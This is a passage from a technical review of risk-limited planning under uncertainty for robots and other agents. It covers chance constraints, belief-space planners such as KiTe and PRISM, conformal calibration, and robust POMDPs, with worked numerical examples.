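The total risk depends on how failures at different steps are correlated, so it can't be calculated from the step-by-step figures alone. If the 1% is the chance that one particular valve has been stuck all along, it is the same 1% at every step and the total is still 1%. At the other extreme, if no two failures can occur in the same run, the hundred risks add up to 100%.

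A cautious planner can use Boole's inequality, which holds however the failures are related:

Pr(failure at any step) ≤ Σₜ Pr(failure at step t)

A planner can keep the total risk within 5% over 100 steps by allowing at most 0.05% at each step. But *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* notes that an equal split can be very conservative. Suppose a robot must pass through a narrow doorway with a 3% chance of hitting the frame, and the other 99 steps carry a risk of 0.02% each. The total is at most 4.98%, which is within the limit, but the equal split rejects the plan because the doorway step exceeds 0.05%. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* instead sets one limit for all the steps together, so the planner can allow more risk where the task requires it.

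Replanning can undo such a limit. Suppose a controller applies a 5% limit to each new ten-step plan and carries out each plan in full before making the next. Every plan meets the limit, but if the risks are independent and each plan carries the full 5%, the probability of at least one failure in twenty plans is 64%. To prevent this, the controller has to subtract the risk it has already taken, as Ho and colleagues' allowance does with cost. Over a run with no fixed end, the permitted risk per step has to keep shrinking, because even a constant 0.05% per step makes a failure more likely than not after about 1,386 steps.

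### What a limit on the final belief leaves out

A chance constraint on the final belief restricts only the final state. If a crashed robot stays crashed, the final belief includes every earlier crash, so the constraint covers the whole run. But many failures don't show in the final state. A robot may bump into a person on its way to a parking place, or a vehicle may exceed a speed limit and slow down again. The final state then looks safe even if the plan was very likely to cause harm earlier.

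In Wang and colleagues' kitchen example, a collision counts only while the robot and an obstacle are in the same cell, so a risk limit on the final belief alone would miss earlier collisions. They avoid part of this problem by limiting the risk at every belief, but the risk can still add up over a plan. With an independent 1% risk at each of 20 steps, the chance of at least one collision is about 18%.

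The modeller can fix this by adding a flag to the state that switches on at the first failure and never switches off. The unsafe end states are those with the flag on, and the probability of ending in one, averaged over all branches, equals the total risk of the run. The flag at most doubles the number of states, but it can increase the number of belief supports by a much larger factor.

The other gap is what happens after the last step. Predictive controllers close it by ending every plan in an invariant set, but with Gaussian disturbances no bounded set is invariant. Suppose the earlier system, in which the next state is x + u + w with control |u| ≤ 1 and target |x| ≤ 1, has independent Gaussian disturbances with mean zero and standard deviation 0.4 instead of bounded ones, and the controller sees the state exactly. From anywhere in the target, the controller's best choice is to aim for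 zero, and the disturbance still carries the state out of the target with probability 1.2% at each step. The probability that the state leaves at least once within 100 steps is 71%, and over unlimited time it is certain to leave. A plan can therefore satisfy a chance constraint at its last step even though the controller cannot keep the state in the target indefinitely.

A probability limit also doesn't account for how bad a failure is, so a scraped bumper counts the same as a head-on crash. Zhitnikov and Indelman suggest instead limiting the conditional value at risk, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. This can limit how far a robot might go into a nearby obstacle.

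### Enforcing the limit during the search

Planners that run while a robot is moving must stop when time runs out, often long before the search is complete. Many use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures one at a time and stores them in a growing tree of actions and observations. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2025) presents a version that enforces a chance constraint with limit δ on every belief in the tree from the beginning of the search. If a simulated future produces a belief that breaks the limit, the planner deletes the action that led to it. It then corrects the estimated values of the earlier actions, because those values included rewards from the deleted branch.

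The planner checks each belief against the risk limit before and after the simulated observation. The belief before the observation is the average of all the beliefs that could follow, so if it exceeds the limit, at least one of them must too, even if the search has not yet sampled the observation that leads to it. The second check is needed because one of the later beliefs can exceed the limit even when the average does not.

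The comparison method, from Jamgochian and colleagues, adds the safety cost to the objective with a weight that it adjusts during the search. It satisfies the constraint only in the limit of infinite search. Until then, its cost estimates include dangerous actions that the search tried but the robot would never choose, so anywhere near a hazard looks bad. In a simulated room with a forbidden area, a robot vacuum cleaner using this method moved as far from the area as it could and never reached its goal. With the new planner, it went around the area and reached the goal.

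In another test, a robot moving along a line had to reach a small target between a cliff and a pit, with only a rough estimate of its starting position. With few simulations per decision, the comparison method crashed in 16 of 70 trials and the new planner in none. With no crashes in 70 trials, the new planner's true crash rate could still be as high as about 4%, at the 95% confidence level.

Both tests set δ to zero, so they test a worst-case constraint more than a chance constraint. The planner represented each belief by 500 sampled states, called particles, and required all of them to be safe. If an unsafe state has probability 0.1%, 500 independent particles will all miss it 61% of the time, and the belief will then pass. Zhitnikov and Indelman treat the particles as the true belief in their proofs and leave this sampling error to later work.

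They ran into a different difficulty when a robot had to cross an area full of tiny obstacles. Some particles ended up inside obstacles and stayed there even if the robot did nothing, so the planner eventually deleted every action, including standing still. They fixed this by discarding the crashed particles before each new step, on the grounds that a robot that is still running has not crashed. This is sound if a crash would stop the robot, but not for a silent fault such as the stuck valve, because the agent keeps running whether or not the fault has occurred.

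The guarantee covers only the part of the tree built so far, so an observation that the search never sampled may still lead to an unacceptable belief. It also depends on bounded motion. With full Gaussian noise, a long enough search would find an unacceptable belief after every action and delete all the actions. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore truncate the noise, at five standard deviations in the cliff test, and argue that this is natural because a robot cannot teleport. That is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which movements are impossible, as with the worst-case test.

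## Robots that plan with continuous beliefs, 2010 to 2026

A robot's position can take infinitely many values, so a planner cannot store a probability for each one as it can for the two states of a valve. Many planners assume instead that the belief is Gaussian. A mean x and a covariance matrix P then describe it completely. The mean is the best estimate, and the covariance records how far off it is likely to be and in which directions. In a linear system, an action u changes them to

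x′ = Ax + Bu, P′ = APAᵀ + Q

where Q is the covariance of the motion noise. A reading then reduces the uncertainty. On a line, if the variance before the reading is P and the sensor's error has variance R, the variance afterwards is 1/(1/P + 1/R). This doesn't depend on what the reading says, so a planner can work out in advance how much a reading will help. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, count a 2010 planner by Platt and colleagues among the foundations of this approach.

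A Gaussian has only one peak. If a robot bumps into a wall but can't tell whether it was the left or right one, a Gaussian belief puts the mean in the middle of the room, where the robot cannot be. Particles, the sampled states that Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner used, can represent both possibilities. The filter moves each particle with its own random disturbance, then copies the particles that fit the next reading and drops those that don't. This takes more computation than a Gaussian does, and a belief of 8,000 particles in a plane has at least 16,000 numbers.

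### A detour to look

A limit on the final belief can make a robot take a detour to find out where it is. Suppose a robot has to stop within 0.5 metres of a charging point 4 metres ahead. Its position estimate has a standard error of 0.5 metres, and every metre it travels adds 0.005 square metres to the variance. Its sensor works only under a lamp 3 metres behind the robot, where a reading has a standard error of 0.1 metres.

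| Route | Length | Standard error at the end | Chance of stopping close enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the charger | 4 m | 0.52 m | 66% |
| By way of the lamp | 10 m | 0.21 m | 98% |

A planner that minimises distance goes straight to the charger if it has no limit on the final belief, or if the limit allows a 40% chance of failure. With a 5% limit, only the route via the lamp meets it, so the planner travels the extra 6 metres without a separate instruction to gather information.

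However, motion noise on the way back undoes some of what the robot learned at the lamp. If the lamp were more than about 11 metres from the charger, the noise would undo so much that neither route would meet the 5% limit.

### Which beliefs can reach the goal

A common way to search for such plans is to grow a tree of beliefs. The planner picks a random target, finds the nearest belief in the tree, applies a random control to it, and adds the resulting belief if the risk of collision is low enough. Several planners define "nearest" using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one belief into another. For Gaussians on a line, the squared distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

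Random search can miss a narrow passage, and a failed search doesn't prove that no plan exists. *PRISM* (Rose, Jewison and How, 2026) avoids these problems by handling the mean and the covariance separately. The robot first holds still while feedback shrinks the spread of its possible positions to a fixed small size. The planner then enlarges the obstacles to allow for that spread and finds a path for the mean as if there were no uncertainty.

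They proved that this finds a plan in finite time if the robot starts and ends at rest, it has enough room and control authority to shrink its initial spread, and the passages between obstacles are wide enough. The proof also assumes that the goal does not require a smaller spread than the controller can maintain, since motion noise keeps the spread above some minimum.

Simulations of a quadrotor among obstacles measured coverage, the share of starting beliefs from which a method found a plan. PRISM covered 100% of the cases that met the theorem's assumptions. In a harder set where the quadrotor was already moving, it covered 97% to 100%, while every other method covered less than 45%. Preparing the map took four to five minutes, finding a path took 0.65 seconds on average, and improving the path took a median of about six seconds.

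These results don't cover hidden information, because the controller corrects its course using the true state. The belief describes only what the planner can't predict before the run. The 1% limit also applies at each step, so the risk can add up along the path.

### A terminal cost instead of a pass mark

A pass mark for the final belief can be hard to set. If it is too high, the planner may find nothing, and if it is too low, the planner may stop at a poor plan. Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2026), in *Terminal Matters*, replace it with a cost that keeps falling as the final belief improves. Their planner, KiTe, minimises

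Σ W(bᵢ, bᵢ₊₁) + w · W(b_N, g)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, g is the goal point and w is a weight that the user chooses. The sum measures the length of the path through belief space. KiTe grows a tree and records the cost of reaching each belief. When a branch reaches the goal region, KiTe adds the terminal cost, and from then on it discards branches that already cost more than the best complete plan. Zhong and colleagues proved that the cost of the best plan approaches the optimum as the search continues, provided the dynamics and costs change smoothly.

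The terminal cost also gives a bound on the chance of arrival. If the final belief has mean x and covariance P, and the goal region is a ball of radius r around g, then

Pr(arrival) ≥ 1 − (‖x − g‖² + tr P) / r²

Here tr P is the sum of the variances. The expression in brackets is the squared Wasserstein distance to the goal, which equals the average squared distance between the robot and the goal point. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m exceeds a value t with probability at most m/t. Taking t = r² gives the bound.

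The bound holds for any distribution with a finite variance, but it is often loose. For the route via the lamp, it guarantees only an 82% chance of reaching the charger, although the true chance is 98%. For the direct route, it is negative. Certifying a 95% chance with the bound requires a standard error of 0.11 metres, although 0.25 metres is enough.

A smaller Wasserstein distance to the goal doesn't always mean a better chance of arriving either. A robot whose belief is centred on the charger with a standard error of 0.25 metres arrives 95.4% of the time. If the belief is centred 0.35 metres away with a standard error of 0.05 metres, the robot arrives 99.9% of the time, but the distance is larger. KiTe would choose the first belief if the path costs were equal.

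Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, raise a similar objection to bounds based on an average, which can be loose when rare but severe failures dominate. They instead constrain the average of the worst outcomes. In simulations of a robot arm putting an object into a partly filled slot, their controller succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 50% for a chance-constrained controller that used a single estimate of the slot's position.

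### How KiTe performed

Zhong and colleagues tested KiTe on three tasks. The first, a version of the game Flappy Bird, has no uncertainty. With a terminal cost, the bird finished nearer the middle of the last gap, and its path cost was only modestly higher.

The second was a simulated car with two parking bays, one preferable to the other. The baselines were two standard planners, AO-RRT and SST, and the Gaussian Belief Tree, which limits the risk of collision but minimises only path cost. KiTe chose the better bay in 99.5% of its plans, compared with 68.5% for the other methods. This is unsurprising, since the baselines' objective didn't include the preference. KiTe also parked successfully most often, but so did a simpler version that penalised only the distance from the estimated position to the goal. In this task, aiming for the middle of the bay seems to have mattered more than accounting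 for uncertainty at the end.

The third task, pushing objects across a table, provides stronger evidence for planning over beliefs. A neural network learned from up to 1,000 random pushes how each object moves and how unpredictable each push is. KiTe could then choose a longer path made of more reliable pushes. In 100 runs with each of the two simulated objects, KiTe succeeded 86% and 88% of the time, compared with 57% and 73% for the distance-only version and 38% and 46% for the best baselines.

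On a real robot, the distance-only version succeeded in 90% of runs with a cracker box and 60% with a toy truck, compared with 65% and 45% for the best baselines. There were only 20 runs per object, so the truck result is twelve successes against nine.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold would make the search harder without the same benefit. That is plausible, but they didn't test a stricter threshold, so their results don't show how much of the gain depends on using a cost function. A cost function also doesn't rule out poor plans. If the best available plan reaches the goal half the time, KiTe will return it unless someone adds a minimum success rate.

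KiTe plans open loop, so it predicts the belief without future observations. It can choose a steadier push, but it would never visit the lamp, because its model doesn't account for the reading it would get there. Its learned covariance also treats errors in different directions as independent, so it can misjudge pushes that tend to slide and rotate an object together.

### Conformal prediction

A planner that uses particles or a learned model needs a measure of how reliable its error estimates are. Conformal prediction provides one from past errors. Suppose an engineer has measured 99 errors. If these and the next error are independent draws from one distribution, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the measured errors.

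With k past errors, ranked from smallest to largest, and a permitted failure rate δ, the bound is the error whose rank is (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The errors don't have to be Gaussian, but there must be at least (1 − δ)/δ of them, which is 19 for a 5% failure rate and 999 for 0.1%.

The method assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, so errors measured on a dry floor don't bound the errors on a wet floor, no matter how many measurements were taken.

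### Separate controllers for arriving, looking and staying safe

Vahs and colleagues argue that a single tree search handles reaching a goal, staying safe and gathering information badly, because these work on different time scales. Avoiding a wall takes fast reactions, whereas planning a detour takes a long view. They give each job to its own controller, and all three share a particle belief:

- **The reference controller** steers the mean of the particles towards the goal, as if the robot were there.
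- **The information controller** makes the smallest change to that command that is still expected to reduce uncertainty fast enough.
- **The safety filter** makes the smallest further change that keeps nearly all the particles out of the unsafe region.

The information controller measures uncertainty by the radius of a ball around the mean that contains the true state with, say, 99% probability. It calculates this radius from the particles by conformal prediction. If the ball is small enough and lies inside the goal region, the robot has arrived with at least that probability, so this condition is a chance constraint on the final belief.

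To get there, the controller uses a belief Lyapunov function, a score that stays positive until the ball is small enough and that some action can always reduce on average. Vahs and colleagues learned this function by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for every step spent uncertain. They proved that the exact solution has the required properties within a certain range, but a trained network only approximates it. In a toy problem with two particles, some action could reduce the learned score as required in 98% of sampled uncertain beliefs, and every simulated run ended with the robot localised.

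The safety filter uses a belief barrier function, which limits how fast each particle can approach the edge of the unsafe region. Conformal prediction determines how many particles the filter must protect. With 8,000 particles and a 1% limit, it must protect 7,921 and can leave the other 79 unprotected.

This calibration is weaker than it may sound because the "past cases" are particles from the robot's own model. If the model underestimates how far the robot drifts, every particle does too. The filter also chooses its command to suit these same particles, so they are not quite a fair sample for judging it. This second bias is probably small with thousands of particles and a few control inputs.

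### What the safety guarantee covers

The filter's guarantee covers the whole interval between two readings. If the risk in each interval is at most δ, the robot stays safe through M intervals with probability at least (1 − δ)^M. A 1% limit gives 60.5% over 50 readings. To guarantee 99% over the same period, the limit has to be about 0.02% per interval, which requires roughly 5,000 particles. (The paper's formula for this conversion contains a slip that would allow 8.8% per interval.)

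The proof also assumes that the filter can always find a permitted command and that a reading never makes an acceptable belief unacceptable. The second assumption excludes the problem the rover had at the rocky tunnel. Vahs and colleagues say they never saw it violated in their tests, but an informative sensor could easily violate it.

### Results against constrained POMDP solvers

Vahs and colleagues simulated two tasks 100 times each. In the first, a robot on a line gets its best readings at the edge of the unsafe region. In the second, it moves in a plane and measures its distance from an antenna. They compared their method with CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, two tree-search solvers by Jamgochian and colleagues. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal, stayed safe, and did both, with the solvers planning in steps of 0.1.

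| Method | Line: reached | Line: safe | Line: both | Antenna: reached | Antenna: safe | Antenna: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW | 52% | 86% | 47% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CPFT-DPW | 66% | 79% | 56% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Reference and safety filter | 51% | 100% | 51% | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Reference and information controller | 100% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| All three controllers | 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 95% |

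The most informative results are from the partial versions of the method. Without the information controller, the robot stayed safe but seldom reached the goal in the antenna task. Without the filter, it learned where it was by entering the unsafe region. The solvers' results also support the argument about time scales. With steps ten times longer, CPFT-DPW reached the goal on the line in 90% of runs but stayed safe in only 35%.

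The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the solvers limit an expected cost, not a probability, and used settings from an earlier paper, while the new method had a network trained in advance for each environment. Vahs and colleagues give no computing times for the solvers, so the comparison doesn't show which method is faster. On hardware, their information controller ran 10 times a second and their safety filter 50 times, with 8,000 particles.

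In a third task, a robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls. The setting η controls how quickly the robot must reduce its uncertainty. The path lengths are averages over successful runs.

| η | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 97% | 7.19 m |
| 1 | 96% | 97% | 7.12 m |
| 0.4 | 97% | 88% | 4.22 m |
| 0.1 | 82% | 89% | 3.07 m |

Requiring the robot to locate itself early adds about 3 metres to its path and raises the share of safe runs from 88% to 97%. But Vahs and colleagues had to loosen the risk limit to 10% per interval, because the robot would not otherwise move from its uncertain starting position. Over the 50 readings in a ten-second run, that limit guarantees only a 0.5% probability of safety. The theorem doesn't explain why the robot was safe far more often than that.

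The controllers can also block each other. In one run, the robot's belief split into two groups of particles, and the filter blocked every move towards the goal because each would have taken one group through the unsafe region. The robot stood still until time ran out. Switching to the most informative direction after a second without progress solved this case, though Vahs and colleagues don't claim that it always works.

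They also tested the method on a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness in two dimensions. The platform represented a spacecraft robot whose cameras have failed and that must find its repair station by detecting impacts with the walls. In one test, the robot bumped into the top wall to narrow its belief, passed through a corridor, and bumped again before it could confirm its arrival. In another, two runs began with the same belief but from different true positions. One needed a single bump, while the other needed further bumps against the left and top walls.

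The learned score came entirely from simulation and worked on the hardware without retraining. These runs show that the method can work in real time, but there are too few of them to estimate a failure rate. An external motion-capture system also supplied the robot's velocity, with noise added, so the robot didn't rely on impacts alone.

### Guarantees that hold on average

In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) calibrate against the system's actual behaviour instead of particles from a model. They sample planning problems, plan with an approximate model, run the plans on the true system and record the largest deviation in each problem. Conformal prediction turns these deviations into a radius q. For a new problem, the planner shrinks the free space and the goal region by q, then treats the approximate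 model as exact. At the last step, a ball of radius q around the predicted state must therefore fit inside the goal. This is a worst-case terminal constraint on a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability.

They tested this on simulated vehicles, using 100 problems for calibration and 100 new ones for each test. For a quadrotor with a learned model, raising the required probability from 30% to 90% increased the share of returned plans that succeeded from about 80% to 100%. Without the margins, about 55% of the same planner's returned plans succeeded. Raising the requirement also increased q, so the planner found plans for fewer problems.

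The guarantee is an average over problems, so it may not hold for a particular problem. If nine problems in ten are easy and the tenth always ends in a crash, a 90% guarantee can still hold, but it doesn't protect an operator who faces only the problems that end in a crash.

The guarantee averages over all problems drawn from the distribution, including those the planner refuses. If the planner finds plans for half of the problems, a 10% failure rate overall allows a 20% failure rate among the plans it returns. For the same reason, a risk limit evaluated at the start can permit a higher risk after a particular observation. In the experiments, the returned plans still met the target.

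The proof also requires the largest deviation over every plan that would work in the approximate model. Nobody can run them all, so Natraj and colleagues tried ten per problem, and an untested plan might deviate more. In their problems, the starting state is known exactly and the robots use no sensors, so q covers only errors in predicting motion. An uncertain starting state would require an additional margin.

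## When the model itself is uncertain, 2015 to 2026

A limit on the probability of an unsafe end state is only as good as the model that supplies the probabilities. In the valve example, the planner assumed that a stuck valve reads "closed" one time in ten, so two "closed" readings left a 0.12% chance that the valve was stuck. If the true rate is four times in ten, the chance is 1.9%:

0.1 × 0.4² / (0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.95²) = 0.016 / 0.828

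If the rate is right but the second reading only repeats the first one's error, the chance stays at 1.16%. Either way, the plan exceeds the 1% limit, even though it meets that limit under the planner's model.

Suppose the engineer knows only that the rate is between 0.1 and 0.4. A third independent "closed" reading lowers the chance to 0.82% even at a rate of 0.4, so a plan that waits for three readings meets the limit at every rate in the range. Waiting for more readings doesn't help if the same error repeats.

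### Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust POMDP replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, a collection of models that the designer believes contains the true one. The least favourable model in the set then determines how good a policy is. For a limit δ on the probability of ending in the unsafe set U, a policy π has to satisfy

Pr(final state in U | π, M) ≤ δ for every model M in the set

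Most researchers maximise the worst-case expected reward instead, which covers the same problem if a safe final state earns 1 and anything else earns 0. According to Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the version in which the agent sees the whole state has been an active research area since the mid-2000s. Work on partial observability came later, including an early paper by Osogami in 2015.

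A worst-case terminal constraint depends only on what is possible, so uncertain probabilities matter much less to it. If the models disagree about what is possible, the planner can include everything that any of them allows, which gives the over-approximation that avoid-only shields need. Robust POMDPs are therefore mainly useful for chance constraints and rewards.

### What nature can choose, and when

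Like Bertsekas and Rhodes, researchers on robust POMDPs describe the uncertainty as a game against nature, but here nature picks probabilities instead of disturbances. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) showed that the result depends on when nature must commit to its choice.

They illustrate this with a delivery drone. Nature chooses once if a dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, and afresh at each step if the cause is changing wind. Some cases fall in between, such as a city that tries different positions for its drone monitors and settles on one after it detects a drone in a no-fly zone.

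If the agent sees the whole state and nature sets the probabilities for each state and action independently, both versions give the same value for a fixed horizon or a discounted reward. The agent then needs no memory, and nature gains nothing by changing its choice. An agent that sees only part of the state usually needs memory, and nature can exploit this. In a small example from Bovy and colleagues, the agent can guarantee a reward of 66⅔ if nature commits at the start, but only 65½ if nature can respond to earlier observations.

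In the valve example, an error rate that nature sets once describes a badly calibrated sensor. A rate that can depend on earlier readings can also describe correlated errors. If nature may raise the rate to 1 after a false "closed", it can make the second reading always repeat the mistake. An upper limit of 0.4 rules this out.

Whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing can matter even more. One of their examples amounts to a prize of 300 that the agent wins with probability p after one action and 1 − p after the other, where nature sets p between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature moves second, it gives the agent's chosen action a 10% chance of winning, so the agent can expect only 30. If nature moves first, the agent can pick an action at random and expect 150.

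The modeller also chooses how much of the state nature observes. A nature that observes the full state can do at least as much harm as one that observes only part of it, so a guarantee against full observation also holds against partial observation, though it may be more conservative.

Bovy and colleagues classified six solution methods published between 2015 and 2021. Four assume that nature chooses the model again after seeing each action, and two assume that it commits before the agent acts. Saghafian's method, one of the four, is formulated for a single fixed but unknown model, but its algorithm solves the version in which the model can change. Against an adversarial nature, this mismatch is conservative but safe, because a nature that can choose again can always repeat its last choice. Solving for a fixed model when the model can change is unsafe, since a policy designed for constant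 drift may fail when the wind changes.

### A finite list of models

Sometimes the uncertainty is about which of a few candidate models is true. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experts who disagree about how to protect an endangered bird species. In a multi-environment POMDP, the candidate models share states, actions and observations but may differ in their probabilities, rewards and starting beliefs. One model is true throughout, but the agent doesn't know which, and nobody has to assign a probability to each.

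The problem becomes almost an ordinary POMDP if the modeller adds the index of the true model to the state as a hidden variable that never changes. It still lacks a prior over the models, so Bovy and colleagues let an adversary choose the starting belief. A worst-case terminal constraint doesn't need a prior, because the initial belief support includes every candidate model.

They also proved that any such problem has a modestly larger equivalent in which the models differ only in their transitions and rewards. Another equivalent has models that differ only in their observations and rewards, but it can be far larger because it simulates all the candidate models at once. The true model determines which simulation the agent observes. Three models with 100 states each would need a million combined states.

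To find a robust policy, the planner works out how well each candidate policy does in each model, then solves a linear program for the best way to choose among the policies at random. Suppose two plans have these chances of ending safely:

| Plan | If model 1 is true | If model 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 80% |
| A one time in three, otherwise B | 70% | 70% |

Plan B alone guarantees a 60% chance of ending safely. The random mixture guarantees 70%, but only before the agent draws a plan. If it draws plan A and model 2 is true, the chance is 50%. A designer who wants the guarantee to hold after the draw has to settle for plan B's 60%.

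Listing every policy is impractical, so the AB-HSVI planner builds on heuristic search value iteration, a standard method that keeps upper and lower bounds on the best value. AB-HSVI repeatedly finds the starting belief that looks worst and searches from there to tighten the bounds, stopping when the bounds for the worst belief nearly meet.

So far, AB-HSVI can solve only small problems. On seven versions of the bird problem, each with three to five states, it finished within an hour on five when the models differed in their observations, two when they differed in their transitions, and one when they differed in both. These instances were deliberately hard. Of 100 randomly generated problems of the smallest size with differing transitions, 65 took less than 30 seconds.

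On RockSample, the rover problem from the earlier tests, AB-HSVI solved a version with 99 states and two candidate models in 1,281 seconds, but did not finish within an hour with three models. When the rocks were far from the start, it failed to finish even with 51 states. On a 3-by-3 grid with one good rock, finding a robust policy for two candidate models took 2 times as long as solving all the models separately. It took 18 times as long with three models and 65 times as long with four.

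The robust policy earned nearly as much reward as a policy designed for the true model, and far more than the worst result from a policy designed for the wrong one. The method therefore seems worthwhile for a few well-chosen candidate models, but it is too slow for long lists.

### Robust planning as a game

In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) proved that a broad class of robust POMDPs is equivalent to two-player games in which each player may see only part of the state. Known algorithms and impossibility results for these games therefore also apply to that class of robust POMDPs. The objectives covered include reaching a goal, avoiding bad states and returning to a place infinitely often.

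The conversion splits each step in two. The agent picks an action, and then nature picks the probabilities of the next state. The permitted probabilities must form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Upper and lower limits on each probability, for example, produce a polytope. Nature then only needs to choose among the corners, because it can produce any point in between by choosing corners at random. The game grows in proportion to the number of corners, which can be large. If an action has 20 possible outcomes, each with a probability between 3% and 7%, the polytope has 184,756 corners.

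The proof also requires nature to choose again at every step and to set the probabilities for each state and action independently. This independence, known as rectangularity, can make a guarantee much weaker. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. An agent that picks between them at random reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. If nature can set the two probabilities independently anywhere between 0 and 1, it can make both zero.

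Under these assumptions, the results for a plan with no fixed last step are as follows.

| What the agent has to guarantee | Nature sees the whole state | Nature may see only part |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid bad states with probability one | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach a goal in every possible run | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach a goal with probability one | EXPTIME-complete | Open |
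| Reach a goal with probability as close to one as required | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Reach a goal or avoid bad states with at least a given probability | Undecidable | Undecidable |

With an uncertain model, deciding whether a policy can avoid bad states with probability one is in the same complexity class as for an ordinary POMDP. The same is true of reaching a goal with probability one, provided nature sees the whole state. A designer who wants to know whether a goal can be reached with probability one can therefore assume that nature sees the whole state and accept a somewhat conservative answer.

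Thresholds are easier to handle when the plan has a fixed last step. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, proved a similar equivalence for rewards and used it to show that an algorithm can decide whether the agent can guarantee a given expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. With a reward of 1 for a safe final state, this covers a chance constraint judged at the start. The same holds for other risk measures, including conditional value at risk. Even with a single known model, the problem is at least as hard as any solvable with polynomial memory, so the result does not imply a fast planner. The question is undecidable for total reward over unlimited time, but for discounted rewards an algorithm can approximate the best guaranteed value as closely as required.

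None of these complexity results directly covers a fixed but unknown fault such as the dented blade. A designer can still use the game as a conservative substitute, because it gives nature more options than a fixed model would, including all of the fixed model's own.

### How far a sensor can drift

Engineers often already have a policy but no reliable range for the sensor's errors. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the largest drift ρ such that the policy loses no more than a permitted amount of its expected value, even if every observation probability moves by up to ρ.

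Suppose the valve policy takes two readings and leaves the second valve open only if both are "closed". If a stuck valve reads "closed" with probability q, cooling water escapes in 0.1 × q² of runs, or 0.1% at the assumed q of 0.1. A limit of 1% allows q to rise to 0.316, a drift of 0.216. Applying the limit instead to the belief after two "closed" readings allows a drift of only 0.143, partly because a closed valve may now read "closed" less often too. Kraske and colleagues measure value from the start of the run, so their method corresponds to the 0.216 figure.

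Once the planner can compute the worst case for a given drift, it can find ρ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. This works because more drift gives nature more options, so the worst case cannot improve as drift increases. For the valve, drifts of 0.5 and 0.25 fail, 0.125 passes, and later trials converge on 0.216.

The worst case is easier to compute if the model errors can vary with the history. For a policy with finite memory, the errors need to depend only on the policy's current memory state, and the worst case can be computed in polynomial time. If the errors must stay fixed throughout, no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The worst-case drift with varying errors is at least as large as with fixed errors, so it is a safe substitute.

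A rover example shows why the two can differ. The rover can cross a sandy corridor if the sand is large and smooth or small and angular, and it measures size before texture. If the sand is actually large and angular, which would trap the rover, it enters the corridor when it gets either size or texture wrong, but not both. If each measurement is normally 99% accurate and that accuracy can drift by 0.1, a fixed error sends the rover into the sand 19.6% of the time, while an error that depends on the size reading does so 20.7% of the time. If the policy is allowed to lose 10% of its value, it can tolerate a drift of 0.108 with fixed errors and 0.101 with errors that depend on the size reading.

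Tolerance varied much more between problems. In the following figures, errors can depend on history, and losses are shares of the policy's normal value.

| Problem | Permitted loss | Tolerated drift |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 5% | 0.003 |
| Tiger | 85% | 0.047 |
| RockSample, 5-by-5 grid | 5% | 0.141 |
| RockSample, 5-by-5 grid | 25% | 0.706 |
| Rover, full navigation task | 20% | 0.200 |

The tiger policy can lose most of its value if its sensor is wrong by five percentage points. In RockSample, even the largest possible drift reduces the value by only 35%. Nearly all the loss in the full rover task comes from wrong readings about an impassable corridor, which leave the rover stuck. Wrong readings about a passable corridor mostly send it on a longer route.

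A medical case study uses a cancer test that misses 20% of early cancers and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy patients. The treatment policy normally achieves 98.53 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. Even the worst possible test would reduce this by no more than about 48 years, so a permitted loss of that size allows for any drift in the test's accuracy.

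The last case study compares two policies for inspecting parts, one designed for a machine that is 99% accurate and the other for one that is about 90% accurate. Each accepts roughly one faulty part in 100 under its own assumptions. As an engineer would expect, the second policy tolerates much more measurement error because it already allows for ten times as much. The analysis still helps the engineer weigh that extra tolerance against the cost of the second policy.

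With history-dependent errors, the method analysed a RockSample policy for a model with 16,385 states in 31 minutes. With fixed errors, it took about three and a half hours on a model with 6,273 states and ran out of memory on a tiger problem with 14 states. The number of separate observation probabilities that affect the result, two in RockSample and ten in that tiger problem, seems to matter more than the number of states.

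The analysis assumes that an observation with zero probability in the original model stays impossible, which excludes faults like the welded contact switch. It also keeps the transition probabilities fixed, so it doesn't cover the second valve becoming less reliable.

### A variable missing from every model

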